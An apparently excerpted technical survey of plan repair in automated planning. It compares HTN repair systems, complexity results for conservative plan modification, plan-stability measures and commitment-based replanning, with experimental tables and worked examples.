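The 2025 comparison tested REWRITE, its name for the method of Höller and colleagues, against SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER. It also proved that the three systems solve different problems, because each uses a different definition of a repaired plan.

Under REWRITE's definition of plan repair, the executed and new actions must together form a plan that the methods could have produced from the original task. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER allow the agent to abandon a task halfway and start it again. *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning* (Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a traveller who takes a bus to the railway station and finds it closed. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER abandon the rail journey and send the traveller to the airport by bus. REWRITE finds no repair, because no method for the journey includes both a bus to the station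 and a bus to the airport.

REWRITE can also find repairs that SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER cannot. Suppose trains and coaches leave from the same terminal, and the method for coach travel applies only to a traveller who is at home. If the trains stop running after the traveller has reached the terminal by bus, REWRITE can treat the bus ride as the first leg of a coach journey, because the traveller was at home when the ride began. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would have to start the coach method at the terminal, where it does not apply.

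The 2024 paper treated SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER as sharing one definition, but the 2025 comparison separates them. SHOPFixer requires the conditions of both actions and methods to hold in the parts of the plan it keeps, while IPyHOPPER checks only the actions. Suppose the workshop's method for catering requires an approved budget, and the finance office withdraws its approval before the agent orders anything. If the caterer would still accept the order, IPyHOPPER leaves it in the plan, whereas SHOPFixer looks for an alternative. Any valid repair under SHOPFixer's definition is also valid under IPyHOPPER's, but the reverse isn't true.

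The right definition depends on what the methods are for. In the toll example, the methods enforce a payment rule, which a system that restarts tasks could break. In the station example, they describe sensible ways to travel, and the strict definition needlessly leaves the traveller stranded.

### The three systems compared

The comparison used three domains from planning competitions: Satellite, where satellites take images of targets; Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and send back data; and Openstacks. Each of 70 problems had 50 test cases, with one random disturbance per case, such as a lost sample or an instrument that needs recalibrating. All three systems started from the same plans and had 300 seconds per case.

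| Domain | Cases | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem* |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

*Leaving out cases in which the disturbance did not break the plan.

The paper's discussion of Rovers mentions more failures than its tables show, but the ranking is the same.

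The systems fail for different reasons. On Rovers, REWRITE proved that 91 of its 98 unsolved cases had no solution under its own definition. On Satellite, it never ran out of time. In one Satellite case, an instrument loses its calibration just before taking an image. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER calibrate it again. REWRITE cannot, because the methods allow calibration only as part of a sequence that ends with an image, so no plan it accepts can contain two calibrations in a row. IPyHOPPER's failures are more often timeouts. All of its failures on Openstacks were timeouts, and it solved only 18 of the 50 cases of the last Rovers problem, while SHOPFixer solved all 50.

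REWRITE was the slowest system in all three domains. On Satellite, the easiest domain, IPyHOPPER was slightly faster than SHOPFixer on average, even though it runs in interpreted Python and SHOPFixer in compiled Lisp. IPyHOPPER was also generally faster on Rovers, but SHOPFixer scaled better to harder problems, and its records of dependencies clearly helped on Openstacks. IPyHOPPER's times varied more from case to case. The 2024 paper recommends SHOPFixer where a wrong action has serious consequences or could leave the agent trapped, but describes its extra computation as wasteful where the situation is forgiving and changes often.

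The five researchers who ran the comparison had all worked on either SHOPFixer or IPyHOPPER. They wrote their own version of REWRITE because no working one was available, and they warn that its running times should be taken with "a large grain of salt", since its inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient. The gap in speed is therefore weaker evidence about the REWRITE approach than the proofs about what each system can solve.

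REWRITE's perfect score on Openstacks is also partly due to a change the researchers made to the domain. In the original version, a lost product or failed shipment often made the goal unreachable, so they added an action that resets an order. This gave all three systems a way to recover, and it helped REWRITE in particular because Openstacks relies more on action preconditions than on methods. The competition domains were built for making plans, and their models often leave out the actions an agent needs to recover when something goes wrong.

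## Whether repair is cheaper than planning anew

Repairing a plan does not guarantee a saving in computation over planning from scratch, even though most of a broken plan is usually still sound. Nebel and Koehler (1995) reached this conclusion through proofs and experiments in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. They also found that a planner that must keep as much of the old plan as possible can face a harder problem than one that starts from scratch.

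### The conservative modification problem

Kambhampati and Hendler wanted their repair system, PRIAR, to salvage as much of the old plan as possible. They hoped this would save planning effort and respect commitments the agent had already made. Nebel and Koehler turned the idea into a yes-or-no question: given a new problem, an old plan and a number k, is there a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old one? They call this kind of repair conservative.

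In the workshop example, the answer is yes for k = 3, because moving to room B keeps three of the six steps. The answer is no for k = 4, because the three steps that involve the room all have to change.

The answer can also depend on what counts as keeping a step. Nebel and Koehler mostly require the kept steps to stay in their old order. One version of this requirement allows new steps only before and after the kept ones, and another also allows them in between. They also consider a looser version that ignores order and counts the steps the two plans share.

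Computer scientists classify such questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and the hardest in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either kind, and most researchers believe there is none. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

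### Why an old plan guarantees no saving

When the old plan is empty and k is 0, conservative repair is the same as planning from scratch, so it can't be easier in general. It isn't harder in general either, because both problems are PSPACE-complete. But an empty old plan is a poor model of a failure that leaves most of the plan intact, so Nebel and Koehler also looked at small changes.

Suppose a repair program were always fast when the new problem has just one more goal than the old one. An agent could then use it to plan from scratch by starting with an empty plan and no goals, adding one goal at a time and repairing the plan after each. This takes only one repair per goal, so planning from scratch would be fast too. If planning from scratch is hard, some of these small repairs must therefore be hard. The argument applies to every repair method, including those that may discard the old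 plan.

Liberatore (2005), in *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, proved a similar result for a change to a single fact in the initial state. He treats the old plan as a hint that the planner may ignore. His proof takes any planning problem and adds an action that achieves the whole goal in one step but requires a fact that no action can make true. This fact is true in the old problem, and the old plan consists of that action alone. In the new problem the fact is false, so the old plan doesn't help and the planner has to solve the problem as it was before the action was added.

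Liberatore also shows that a planner can prepare for changes to any problem by storing a table of polynomial size, in which it can quickly look up whether a variant with a fixed number of changed facts has a solution. With 100 facts and two changes, the table would cover around 10,000 variants. The planner would have to do the hard computation needed to fill in the table before anything went wrong.

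### Why keeping steps can be harder than planning

Nebel and Koehler also found a class of problems that are easy to solve from scratch but hard to solve while keeping most of an old plan. In these problems, each action changes a single fact, and a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists.

The canteen serves three courses, each with a meat dish and a vegetarian dish, so the fridge holds six dishes. The old plan has ten steps. The first six throw out the dishes one by one, and the last four open the canteen, with steps such as unlocking the door and switching on the lights. The new goal still requires an open canteen and an empty fridge, but the manager must now also sign off lunch. She signs only after the staff have served every course and every guest has eaten something they like. The staff can't serve food until the canteen is fully open.

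From scratch, this is easy. The staff open the canteen, serve all six dishes, get the signature and throw out the leftovers.

Suppose the agent must keep at least seven of the ten old steps in their old order, so it can drop only three. Opening the canteen before throwing out any food would mean dropping all four old steps that open the canteen. The agent therefore has to save one dish from each course by dropping the step that throws it out, which uses up its three changes. The dishes it saves must give every guest something to eat, and one guest might accept only the meat starter or the vegetarian dessert. The number of possible menus doubles with each course, from eight for three courses to over a billion for thirty. Deciding whether a suitable menu exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

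Conservative repair is therefore NP-complete here, although planning from scratch is easy and the new goal adds only one condition. The difficulty in the canteen example comes from the order of the steps. If order did not count, the agent could keep all ten old steps by opening the canteen first and throwing out the food last. Nebel and Koehler could not find any easy planning problem for which repair becomes NP-complete when order is ignored, but they did not prove that none exists.

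They also proved that finding the largest part of an old plan that a new plan can keep is PSPACE-hard. A planner therefore has no quick general way to work out what to keep before it starts planning.

### Experiments with two reuse systems

Nebel and Koehler tested SPA, the system that searches outwards from an old plan, on building a stack of eight toy blocks, starting from old plans for stacks of various sizes. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and the new problem, modifying the old plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks in the new problem started on top of others, the time saved became less predictable. When some blocks started on top of others in both problems, modifying the old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as planning from scratch.

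SPA also had to decide which old block corresponded to which new one. Its general-purpose matching method took time that grew exponentially with the number of blocks. A second system, MRL, was always slower when it reused plans for toy blocks, because any block could match any other. Reusing plans saved time on email tasks, where messages and mailboxes are different types of object, so there are fewer possible matches.

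An agent that repairs its own plan can skip this step, because room A in the old plan is still room A. MRL's email results are therefore a better guide to repair after a failure than its results with blocks. Nebel and Koehler acknowledge that the tests were narrow. They also ran SPA without the special guidance for toy blocks that makes it much faster.

### Why repair is often faster in practice

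Other experiments, such as van der Krogt and de Weerdt's, favour repair more clearly. Nebel and Koehler (1993), in *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation*, report that PRIAR's reuse of old plans saved 79% of the running time on average. This saving is partly due to a weak baseline, because PRIAR's planning from scratch slowed down much faster than its repair as the problems grew. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) more cautiously summarises the experimental literature as showing that, for similar problems, modifying a plan is "somewhat more efficient" on average.

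These results are consistent with the theorems because the researchers did not design their test problems to be worst cases, and the systems did not try to keep as many steps as possible. PRIAR, for instance, decides what to keep in polynomial time, so it can't find the largest reusable part in every case. Most repair systems start searching from the old plan because it is a promising starting point, and drop any parts that hinder the search.

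Researchers in case-based planning, which solves new problems by adapting stored solutions, made the same point about derivational analogy, which stores the decisions that led to a plan and replays them on the new problem. *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* (Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau, 2002) gives an example with two trucks. In the old plan, one truck takes a package from A to B, where a second truck brings another package from D. The first truck then takes both packages to C. If the second truck is unavailable, a conservative planner sends the first truck from B to D and back to fetch the other package, then resumes the old plan. Derivational analogy replays the decisions as far as B, finds that the next decision no longer applies, and plans the rest from there.

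Au and colleagues also estimate how much search replay can save. A planner that has b options at each decision and needs d decisions may have to search about bᵈ possibilities. If l of the replayed decisions survive in the final plan, it may have to search only about bᵈ⁻ˡ. With three options and ten decisions, keeping four decisions reduces the search from 59,049 possibilities to 729. If none survive, the search is as large as when planning from scratch. The estimate leaves out the time needed to find a suitable old case.

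In *Case-based planning* (2006), Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann present this as the solution to an apparent contradiction between theory and experiment. But they overstate Nebel and Koehler's result when they say it proves that adapting a plan is harder than planning. Nebel and Koehler proved this only for conservative adaptation in some restricted classes of problem.

### A test that insists on the closest plan

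Saetti and Scala tested planners that must find the plan closest to the old one. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which reusing an old action carries no penalty, while adding a new action or leaving out an old one carries a penalty of 1. The solution with the lowest total penalty is the closest plan. The translation makes the problem only modestly larger, in proportion to the length of the old plan.

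One, two or five random actions disturbed each problem before planning began. Two planners then had 30 minutes to find either the closest plan to the old one or an optimal plan from scratch. One used A*, a standard search method, without a useful heuristic. The other, Delfi1, won a planning competition in 2018.

| Random actions | A*: repair | A*: from scratch | Delfi1: repair | Delfi1: from scratch |
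|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60 | 83 | 82 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 75 | 82 |
| 5 | 53 | 59 | 71 | 79 |

*Problems solved, out of 106 in each row.*

Repair lost its advantage as the disturbance grew. Saetti and Scala suggest that this happened because the planner keeps trying to reuse actions that have become less relevant. With A*, repair solved 193 problems and planning from scratch solved 181, but this lead depends on one domain, Caldera. Without Caldera, planning from scratch leads by 154 to 148. In every Caldera problem that both methods solved, the old plan's actions were still enough to reach the goal, so there was little to repair.

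### When reuse is provably tractable

de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, looked for conditions under which reuse is guaranteed to be manageable. They measure a problem by its size n and by a second number k, the parameter, which should be small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where f can be any computable function and c is a constant. The time may grow very fast with k, but for any given k it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

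In their main version, the agent keeps the whole old plan and adds steps before it, to reach the state where the old plan began, and after it, to reach the new goal. The results are the same if the agent may first remove steps from the beginning and end of the old plan, much as PLANEX rejoined a plan partway through.

| What is small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of added steps | No |
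| The number of different actions available for added steps | Yes |
| The number of variables those actions mention | No |
| The number of values those actions mention | No |
| Both the variables and the values | Yes |

A small number of added steps is not enough to make the problem tractable, because an agent that can choose from 1,000 actions has a billion possible sequences of three steps. Limiting the choice of actions helps because each action always sets the same variables to the same values. The final state therefore depends only on which actions the agent used and the order in which it last used each one. Three actions can lead to at most 16 different states, however many steps the agent takes. Ten actions can lead to up to almost ten million, so a tractable problem may still take a long time to solve.

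de Haan and colleagues suggest that repair after a failed step may be tractable when limited resources leave the agent few actions to choose from. In case-based planning, the planner can usually choose from all the actions in the model, and there may be a great many. They conclude that such a planner needs a good heuristic for picking out the actions worth considering.

The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can also insert steps in the middle of the old plan. The problem is then intractable even when there are few added steps, actions, variables and values, because the planner still has to decide where each step goes. For example, there are over 96 million ways to insert the same action five times into a plan of 100 steps.

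### What computing time leaves out

All these theorems concern how computing time grows in the worst case. The workshop plan has only six steps, so a program could almost instantly consider all 64 ways of keeping or dropping them. Conservative repair would therefore take the organiser very little time, whatever its complexity class.

The theorems also assign no value to the steps an agent keeps. Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as much of the old plan as possible makes sense only when the agent is penalised for dropping planned steps. Liberatore gives the example of an agent that has already scheduled the actions of its old plan, so dropping them carries an extra penalty. The workshop speaker's ticket for Tuesday likewise gives the organiser a reason to look for a plan that keeps the date, even if planning from scratch would be faster.

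## Measuring how much of a plan survives

An agent that wants to keep its old plan, for the sake of a speaker's ticket or for any other reason, needs a way to tell how much of that plan a new one keeps. The usual measure, which Fox and colleagues proposed in 2006, is the plan distance: the number of actions found in only one of the two plans. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write it as

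D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π is the old plan, π′ is the new plan, and π \ π′ is what remains of the old plan after crossing out every action that the new plan also contains. Repetitions count. If the old plan waters a field three times and the new one waters it twice, one watering is missing and the distance is 1.

In the workshop example, moving to room B replaces three actions and moving to Wednesday replaces four, so the distances are 3 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 4 = 8.

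These distances are hard to interpret without the lengths of the plans. A distance of 6 is half the maximum for two plans of six actions each, but a tiny fraction of it for two plans of 600. Dividing each distance by the total number of actions in both plans gives 0.5 for room B and 0.67 for Wednesday, which an organiser could compare with figures from larger events.

When a plan fails halfway, the result also depends on whether the old plan includes the actions already taken. The agent that met an unexpected wall on its way to a key had made one of its seven planned moves. The direct new route scores 5 + 6 = 11, and the route that doubles back scores 4 + 3 = 7. Both totals include the move already made, because neither new route repeats it. Counting only the remaining moves lowers the scores to 10 and 6.

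A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it favours plans that keep unneeded actions. The wasteful repair moves the workshop to Wednesday but leaves the Tuesday projector and speaker in the plan. It drops two old actions (the reservation and the invitations) and adds four, so its distance is 6. The tidy Wednesday plan also drops the Tuesday projector and speaker, so its distance is 8. The formula therefore rates the wasteful repair as more stable, even though it hires a second projector and confirms the speaker for two different days.

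### What Fox and colleagues argued and what they measured

Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself, and then compared two ways of achieving it. They argued that when a new plan resembles the old one, the agent's behaviour stays coherent, so observers need less mental effort to follow it. The program that carries out the plan also has less to adjust to. Saetti and Scala apply the argument about observers to plans that people have already approved after laborious checking. Goldman and colleagues likewise write that radical changes in response to trivial upsets confuse users.

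In their experiments, Fox and colleagues changed the initial state or the goal and compared LPG-adapt's repairs with plans made from scratch. The repaired plans were closer to the original plans, and the repair system could also produce them more efficiently.

It is unsurprising that a system that starts from the old plan stays closer to it than one that plans from scratch. Still, the result shows that the difference appears in practice and that a plan can be kept stable without taking extra computing time. It doesn't show whether people find the closer plan easier to follow. To find out, researchers would have to give people an old plan and a new one, and measure how long they take to check the changes and how many they miss.

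Goldman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with failures during execution. They wrote the disturbances by hand, including failed shipments, lost samples and power failures, and took care that none made the goal unreachable or changed the kind of problem. For example, every route in the original problems works in both directions, so no disturbance let a rover drive from one place to another but not back. They left out changes of goal, partly because they had no good way to measure the size of such a change. Without that measure, it is hard to interpret how much a plan has changed, since a large revision may be a proportionate response to a large change in the goal.

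Repair kept its advantage in stability over replanning in both LPG and SHOPFixer, Goldman and colleagues' own hierarchical system. Its advantage in speed was less consistent, since LPG clearly saved time only on the factory problems. SHOPFixer was faster overall when repairing than when replanning, but its repair times exclude the work of recording dependencies while making the original plan. Goldman and colleagues timed that work separately and concluded that it did not slow planning too much.

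### Counting order and outcome

Plan distance ignores the order of actions, so it treats a plan and its reverse as identical. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) proposes a measure that accounts for both the order of the actions and the state in which the plan ends.

To account for order, they borrow the method programmers use to compare two versions of a file. It finds the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, even if other actions come in between. Every action outside this series counts as missing or extra. In their example, the old plan is A B C D and the new one is Y A C Z. The longest common series is A C, so B and D are missing and Y and Z are extra. Dividing these four actions by the two plans' total of eight gives a plan difference of 0.5. The plans A B and B A also have a plan difference of 0.5, but their plan distance is 0.

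For the outcome, they list every fact that the planning model can express and count those that are true at the end of one plan but false at the end of the other. Dividing by the number of facts in the list gives the state difference. Plan proximity combines the two:

PP = 1 − α × (plan difference) − (1 − α) × (state difference)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Patrón and Birch suggest 0.5 unless the application needs a different value. Two plans with the same actions in the same order and the same outcome have a proximity of 1.

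Suppose a courier plans to deliver parcels to four customers in a fixed order, using van 1. The model records only which customers have their parcels, so all the revised plans below have the same outcome as the old one.

| Revised plan | Plan distance (0 = same) | Plan proximity (1 = same) |
|---|---|---|
| Van 1, in reverse order | 0 | 0.625 |
| Van 1 for three customers, a bicycle for the last | 2 | 0.875 |
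| Van 2, in the original order | 8 | 0.5 |

The reversed round is the most stable plan when measured by plan distance, but plan proximity ranks the plan that sends the last parcel by bicycle as more stable. A customer expecting the first delivery of the day would probably prefer the bicycle plan, since reversing the round would make that delivery the last.

Order doesn't always matter, though. The workshop organiser can print the badges at any time, but moving that action from the end of the plan to the beginning raises the plan difference from 0 to 0.17. The measure works on sequences, so it treats an order the planner happened to choose the same as one required for the plan to work.

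The state difference is also flawed, because it depends on how many facts the model contains. Suppose each action in the workshop plan makes one fact true, such as "room A is reserved for Tuesday". The outcomes of the old plan and the room B plan then differ in six facts. The state difference is 0.3 in a model with 20 facts and 0.03 in a model with 200. Adding facts about rooms that nobody is considering would make the same two plans look more alike.

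Patrón and Birch also state that plan proximity has the properties of a distance function, but it doesn't. The distance between a plan and itself must be 0, whereas the proximity is 1. Subtracting the proximity from 1 fixes this, but the result can still violate the triangle inequality. For example, suppose one plan consists of A alone, another of B alone, and a third of A and then B. With all the weight on the plan difference, the two-step plan is 1/3 away from each of the others, but those two are 1 apart, which is more than the 2/3 total by way of the two-step plan. So an agent that revises its plan several times can't add up the changes to get an upper limit on how far it has moved from the original.

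### Comparing plans by compressing them

Goldman and colleagues also object that plan distance, besides ignoring order, treats any two actions that are not identical as completely different. Switching from truck 1 to truck 2 for a trip by road counts as just as big a change as switching to a vaporetto, a Venetian water bus.

They use the normalized compression distance instead. A compression program shortens a text by replacing repeated passages with references to their first appearance. If two plans are similar, the second adds little to the compressed size of the first. Writing C(x) for the compressed size of plan x and C(xy) for that of both plans together, the distance is

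NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose the old plan compresses to 400 bytes and the new one to 420. If the two compress together to 460 bytes, the distance is 60/420, or about 0.14. If they share almost nothing and compress together to 800 bytes, the distance is 400/420, or about 0.95.

If the courier had forty customers instead of four, one revised plan might have van 2 make the whole round in the original order, and another might have forty different couriers take one parcel each. Plan distance and plan proximity would give both revisions the same score, because neither keeps any of the old actions. Compression distance would rate the van 2 plan as closer to the original, because a compressor can encode one repeated new name more briefly than forty different ones.

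In all three domains that Goldman and colleagues tested, for both LPG and SHOPFixer, repaired plans were closer to the original by this measure than new plans were. Their stability result therefore does not depend on treating all changed actions alike.

They argue for compression distance over plan distance partly on the basis of a graph of replanned factory problems, in which plan distance fluctuates much more from problem to problem. But a steadier measure is not necessarily more accurate. Some of the new plans may have changed much more than others, and a good measure should reflect that.

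Compression distance also has practical drawbacks. It depends on how the plans are written, so giving the trucks longer names can change the result even if the trucks do exactly the same things. It is unreliable for very short texts, such as a workshop plan of six lines, because the compressor finds little repetition in them. It is also hard to interpret, because a compression distance of 0.3 does not correspond to any particular list of changes, whereas a plan distance of 6 means the organiser has six differences to look through.

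### Finding the closest plan

LPG-adapt searches for a plan near the old one but can't guarantee that no closer plan exists. Saetti and Scala's translation into an ordinary planning problem does guarantee this if the planner finds an optimal solution.

In the translated problem, the planner works in two phases. It first builds the new plan, and then accounts for every old action that it has left out. It can use five kinds of action:

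| Kind of action | When the planner can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an action from the old plan | While building, up to the number of times it occurs in the old plan | 0 |
| Repeat an old action more often than the old plan did | While building, after reusing all its occurrences | 1 |
| Use an action that was not in the old plan | While building | 1 |
| Switch to accounting | Once, when the new plan is complete | 0 |
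| Give up an old action | While accounting, for each old action not reused | 1 |

The first three kinds of action have the same preconditions and effects as the original actions, so the new plan will work in the original problem. For each action in the old plan, the translation adds a fact that becomes true when the planner either reuses the action or gives it up. The new goal adds all of these facts to the original goal, so the planner can't avoid the penalty for giving up an old action by ignoring it. Counters track how many times the planner has used each old action.

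For the workshop, the planner can reuse the actions for the projector, speaker and badges without penalty and add three actions for room B at a penalty of 3. It then switches to accounting and gives up the three actions for room A, which adds another 3. The total penalty, 6, is the plan distance. The tidy Wednesday plan has a total penalty of 8, but the cluttered one, with its spare projector and doubly booked speaker, also totals 6, so the penalties don't favor room B over it. The room prices can't break the tie because the penalties replace the original action costs.

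Saetti and Scala first tested the method in 2022, using disturbances of one, two or five random actions, as in their later study. They used three planners that search for an optimal solution and two, Lama and BFWS, that accept the first solution they find.

| Planner | Problems | Solved by repair | Solved from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, no useful heuristic | 318 | 189 | 118 |
| A*, with a simple heuristic (hmax) | 318 | 234 | 125 |
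| Delfi1 | 318 | 229 | 243 |
| Lama | 348 | 263 | 247 |
| BFWS | 348 | 175 | 173 |

A* benefits because it tries the free actions first, so it begins by retracing the old plan. Delfi1 also examined fewer states in most of the repair problems, but it often ran out of time because preparing the translated problems took so long. A*'s large lead shrank in the later study, where the version without a useful heuristic was only narrowly ahead, mainly because planning from scratch solved 63 more problems than before.

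The gains in stability are clearer. Among the problems that Delfi1 solved both ways, repair reduced the average distance in every domain, for instance from 8.85 to 1.82 in Data-Net and from 29.10 to 0.65 in Termes, where robots build towers out of blocks. With the translation, Lama's plans were closer to the old ones in six of the seven domains, but in Termes their average distance rose from 605 to 1,160. Saetti and Scala suggest that the old plans there were too long to guide the search usefully. Since Lama stops at its first solution, the penalties can steer it towards the old plan but can't guarantee a result close to it.

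Saetti and Scala disturbed the problems with random actions, which probably helps explain why the closest plans are so close. If the agent can reverse a random action, it can undo the disturbance and then follow the whole old plan. Undoing five actions one by one would add at most five to the distance. The agent can't undo a broken machine or a withdrawn room this way, so the closest plan after such a failure may be much further from the old one.

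The comparison with LPG-adapt covers only three domains because the other four have conditional effects, which LPG-adapt could not handle. Each row below gives average distances for the problems that both systems solved.

| Domain | Planner for the translated problem | Solved: LPG-adapt | Solved: translation | Distance: LPG-adapt | Distance: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | Delfi1 | 16 | 14 | 126.5 | 14.5 |
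| Agricola | Lama | 16 | 43 | 136.1 | 106.7 |
| Data-Net | Delfi1 | 48 | 48 | 4.94 | 1.85 |
| Data-Net | Lama | 48 | 48 | 4.94 | 2.73 |
| Termes | Delfi1 | 54 | 35 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Termes | Lama | 54 | 48 | 0.79 | 108.0 |

Here Lama had the full 30 minutes to improve on its first solution. The Delfi1 rows show how far LPG-adapt falls short of the best possible result. In Agricola, based on a farming board game, LPG-adapt's plans were almost nine times as far from the old plan as they needed to be. In Termes they were nearly as close as possible, and LPG-adapt solved 19 problems that Delfi1 could not. An agent that needs some repair quickly may do better with local search, while the translation suits cases where it is important to change as few actions as possible and the planner has time to finish.

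Changed actions are rarely all equally expensive, and the translation allows their penalties to differ. An organiser who knew about the speaker's ticket could raise the penalty for giving up the Tuesday confirmation to the price of the ticket. The Room B plan would then beat the tidy Wednesday plan by a wider margin, but it would still tie with the cluttered one, which keeps the Tuesday confirmation even though it holds the workshop on Wednesday. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) compares repair and replanning by commitment, not similarity.

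## Why a similar plan can still break commitments

Plan distance, proposed by Fox and colleagues, counts every changed action equally, whether or not anyone relied on it. In 2005, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued that the main reason to keep a plan's structure is that other people rely on it. In their view, a planner revising a plan needs a list of the commitments, and an instruction to change as little as possible is a poor substitute.

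### Why others' reliance matters

Planners usually leave other people out of the model, because planning for everyone at once is very complex and often unnecessary. A traveller can find a good route without consulting friends, and nobody depends on that route until the traveller shares it. A friend may then arrange to meet the traveller along the way. The original model still leaves out the friend, so it no longer covers everything that makes a plan good. Researchers' reasons for preserving an old plan had included the cost of rescheduling, promises to others and acceptance by users. Cushing and Kambhampati traced all three to the people missing from the model.

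In one of their examples, Romeo plans to drive to Los Angeles for a conference and arranges to meet his friend Bob there. Then the conference hotel burns down. A planner that changes the plan as little as possible still sends Romeo to Los Angeles, so he keeps his appointment. But it would send him there even if he had no appointment, and he might lose far less by cancelling on Bob than by making the drive and booking a new hotel.

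Staying close to the old plan can also break a promise. In another version, the conference goes ahead, but Romeo has forgotten his sneakers and can't walk far in dress shoes. He has promised to meet Bob at a science museum at noon, and none of his other stops is close enough to walk from. To keep the promise, the planner has to replace the walks to and from the museum, but one that avoids changes may well drop the visit instead.

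Cushing and Kambhampati would add the meeting to the problem as a new goal, with a reward for being at the museum within five minutes of noon. The planner could then solve the problem from scratch. Romeo's visit to Boston a month later would stay as it was, because nothing about it has changed.

Tewari later proved a version of their claim for a model in which replanning takes no effort. When replanning does take effort, there can be other reasons to keep a plan. For example, if engineers have tested a plan in simulation because they don't fully trust the planner's model, a very different plan needs new tests even if nobody else knows about the old one.

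### Restart, similarity and commitments

In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) distinguish three kinds of replanning by what the old plan adds to the new problem. In a restart, the old plan adds nothing. In replanning for similarity, the planner tries to keep the old actions so that people and programs have less to recheck. In replanning for commitments, the planner tries to keep whatever other agents rely on.

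In earlier work, Talamadupula and colleagues illustrated all three with planetary rovers. A rover that finds a rock in its path can discard its route and compute another. Changes to its plan may have to satisfy human mission controllers and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board, so keeping the new plan similar to the old one reduces this work. If a second rover depends on the first to send its experimental results back to base, any new plan for the first rover should still include sending them.

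They also describe a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend plans to meet them at the airport. The traveller has committed only to the meeting, so they can change flights if a cheaper fare appears. A planner that keeps the original flights preserves more of the plan than the friend needs.

To compare the three kinds fairly, Talamadupula and colleagues turn them all into planning problems with soft goals, which the planner may leave unmet for a penalty. The goals have to be soft because the event that broke the plan may have made some old actions or commitments impossible. With strict goals, the planner might find no plan.

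To keep the new plan similar to the old one, the planner gets a copy of each kind of action the old plan used. The copy has the same effects as the original, plus an effect that records which action the agent took and on which objects. Each action in the old plan then becomes a soft goal, which the planner meets by using that action again.

For commitments, a program simulates the old plan and lists the facts involving other agents that the plan makes true, such as "package 3 is with packager 1". The copied actions now record these facts, and each fact becomes a soft goal. Any action that makes the fact true satisfies the goal, even if it was not in the old plan. However, the record doesn't include a time, so delivering a package hours late still counts as keeping the commitment. Romeo's goal of meeting Bob at noon is stricter because it specifies when they must meet.

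### The warehouse experiment

Talamadupula and colleagues tested the three kinds of replanning in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports carry packages from shelves to packagers. Packages can fall off, and vehicles can break down and need a tow to a garage. The 48 problems each had between one and twelve packages. They ran the same planner, SGPlan5, on every problem with each set of goals, for up to 90 minutes per run. Each unmet similarity or commitment goal carried a penalty of 1.

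Restarting was orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods. Replanning for similarity kept the most old actions, but it was very slow even on small problems and generally broke more commitments than either of the other methods. The paper gives two reasons for the broken commitments. The few actions that differ from the old plan may be the ones that created the commitments, and the actions that stay may no longer fulfil them because the world has changed. For example, a forklift might drive to its usual meeting point after the package has fallen off somewhere else.

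We can learn little about repair algorithms from the speed result, because SGPlan5, unlike LPG-adapt, searched from scratch every time. Talamadupula and colleagues dismiss this difference by citing Nebel and Koehler, whose proofs concern only the worst case.

The result on commitments is more relevant, though the experiment defines a commitment broadly. It counts every package that a forklift held, even if it made no difference to any other agent which forklift held it. The graphs also omit problems that timed out, so the three methods' results may not cover exactly the same problems.

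### The workshop loses its room for a morning

Suppose the venue takes back room A for Tuesday morning only, which is the only time the speaker can come. The announced actions specify a day but no hour, so the organiser can hold the workshop in the afternoon without changing the reservation, the refreshments or the invitations. Replacing the speaker changes one action, which gives a plan distance of 2. Moving to room B still has a distance of 6, but it keeps the speaker.

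Weighting the actions can reverse this ranking, and Saetti and Scala's translation allows weights. Suppose dropping the original speaker carries a penalty of 10, and dropping or adding any other action carries a penalty of 1. Changing the speaker now scores 10 + 1 = 11, while room B still scores 6. Any penalty above 5 for dropping the speaker would put room B first, so the organiser doesn't need a precise estimate of how much the cancellation would harm the speaker.

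But a weight on an action protects only that action. If the cluttered Wednesday plan has a new speaker, it still avoids the penalty of 10 because it leaves the original speaker confirmed for Tuesday. A soft goal that the original speaker gives the talk would penalize this plan.

| Revised plan | Plan distance | Weighted distance | Penalty if the original speaker can't give the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
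| Room A on Tuesday afternoon, new speaker | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Room B on Tuesday morning, original speaker | 6 | 6 | 0 |
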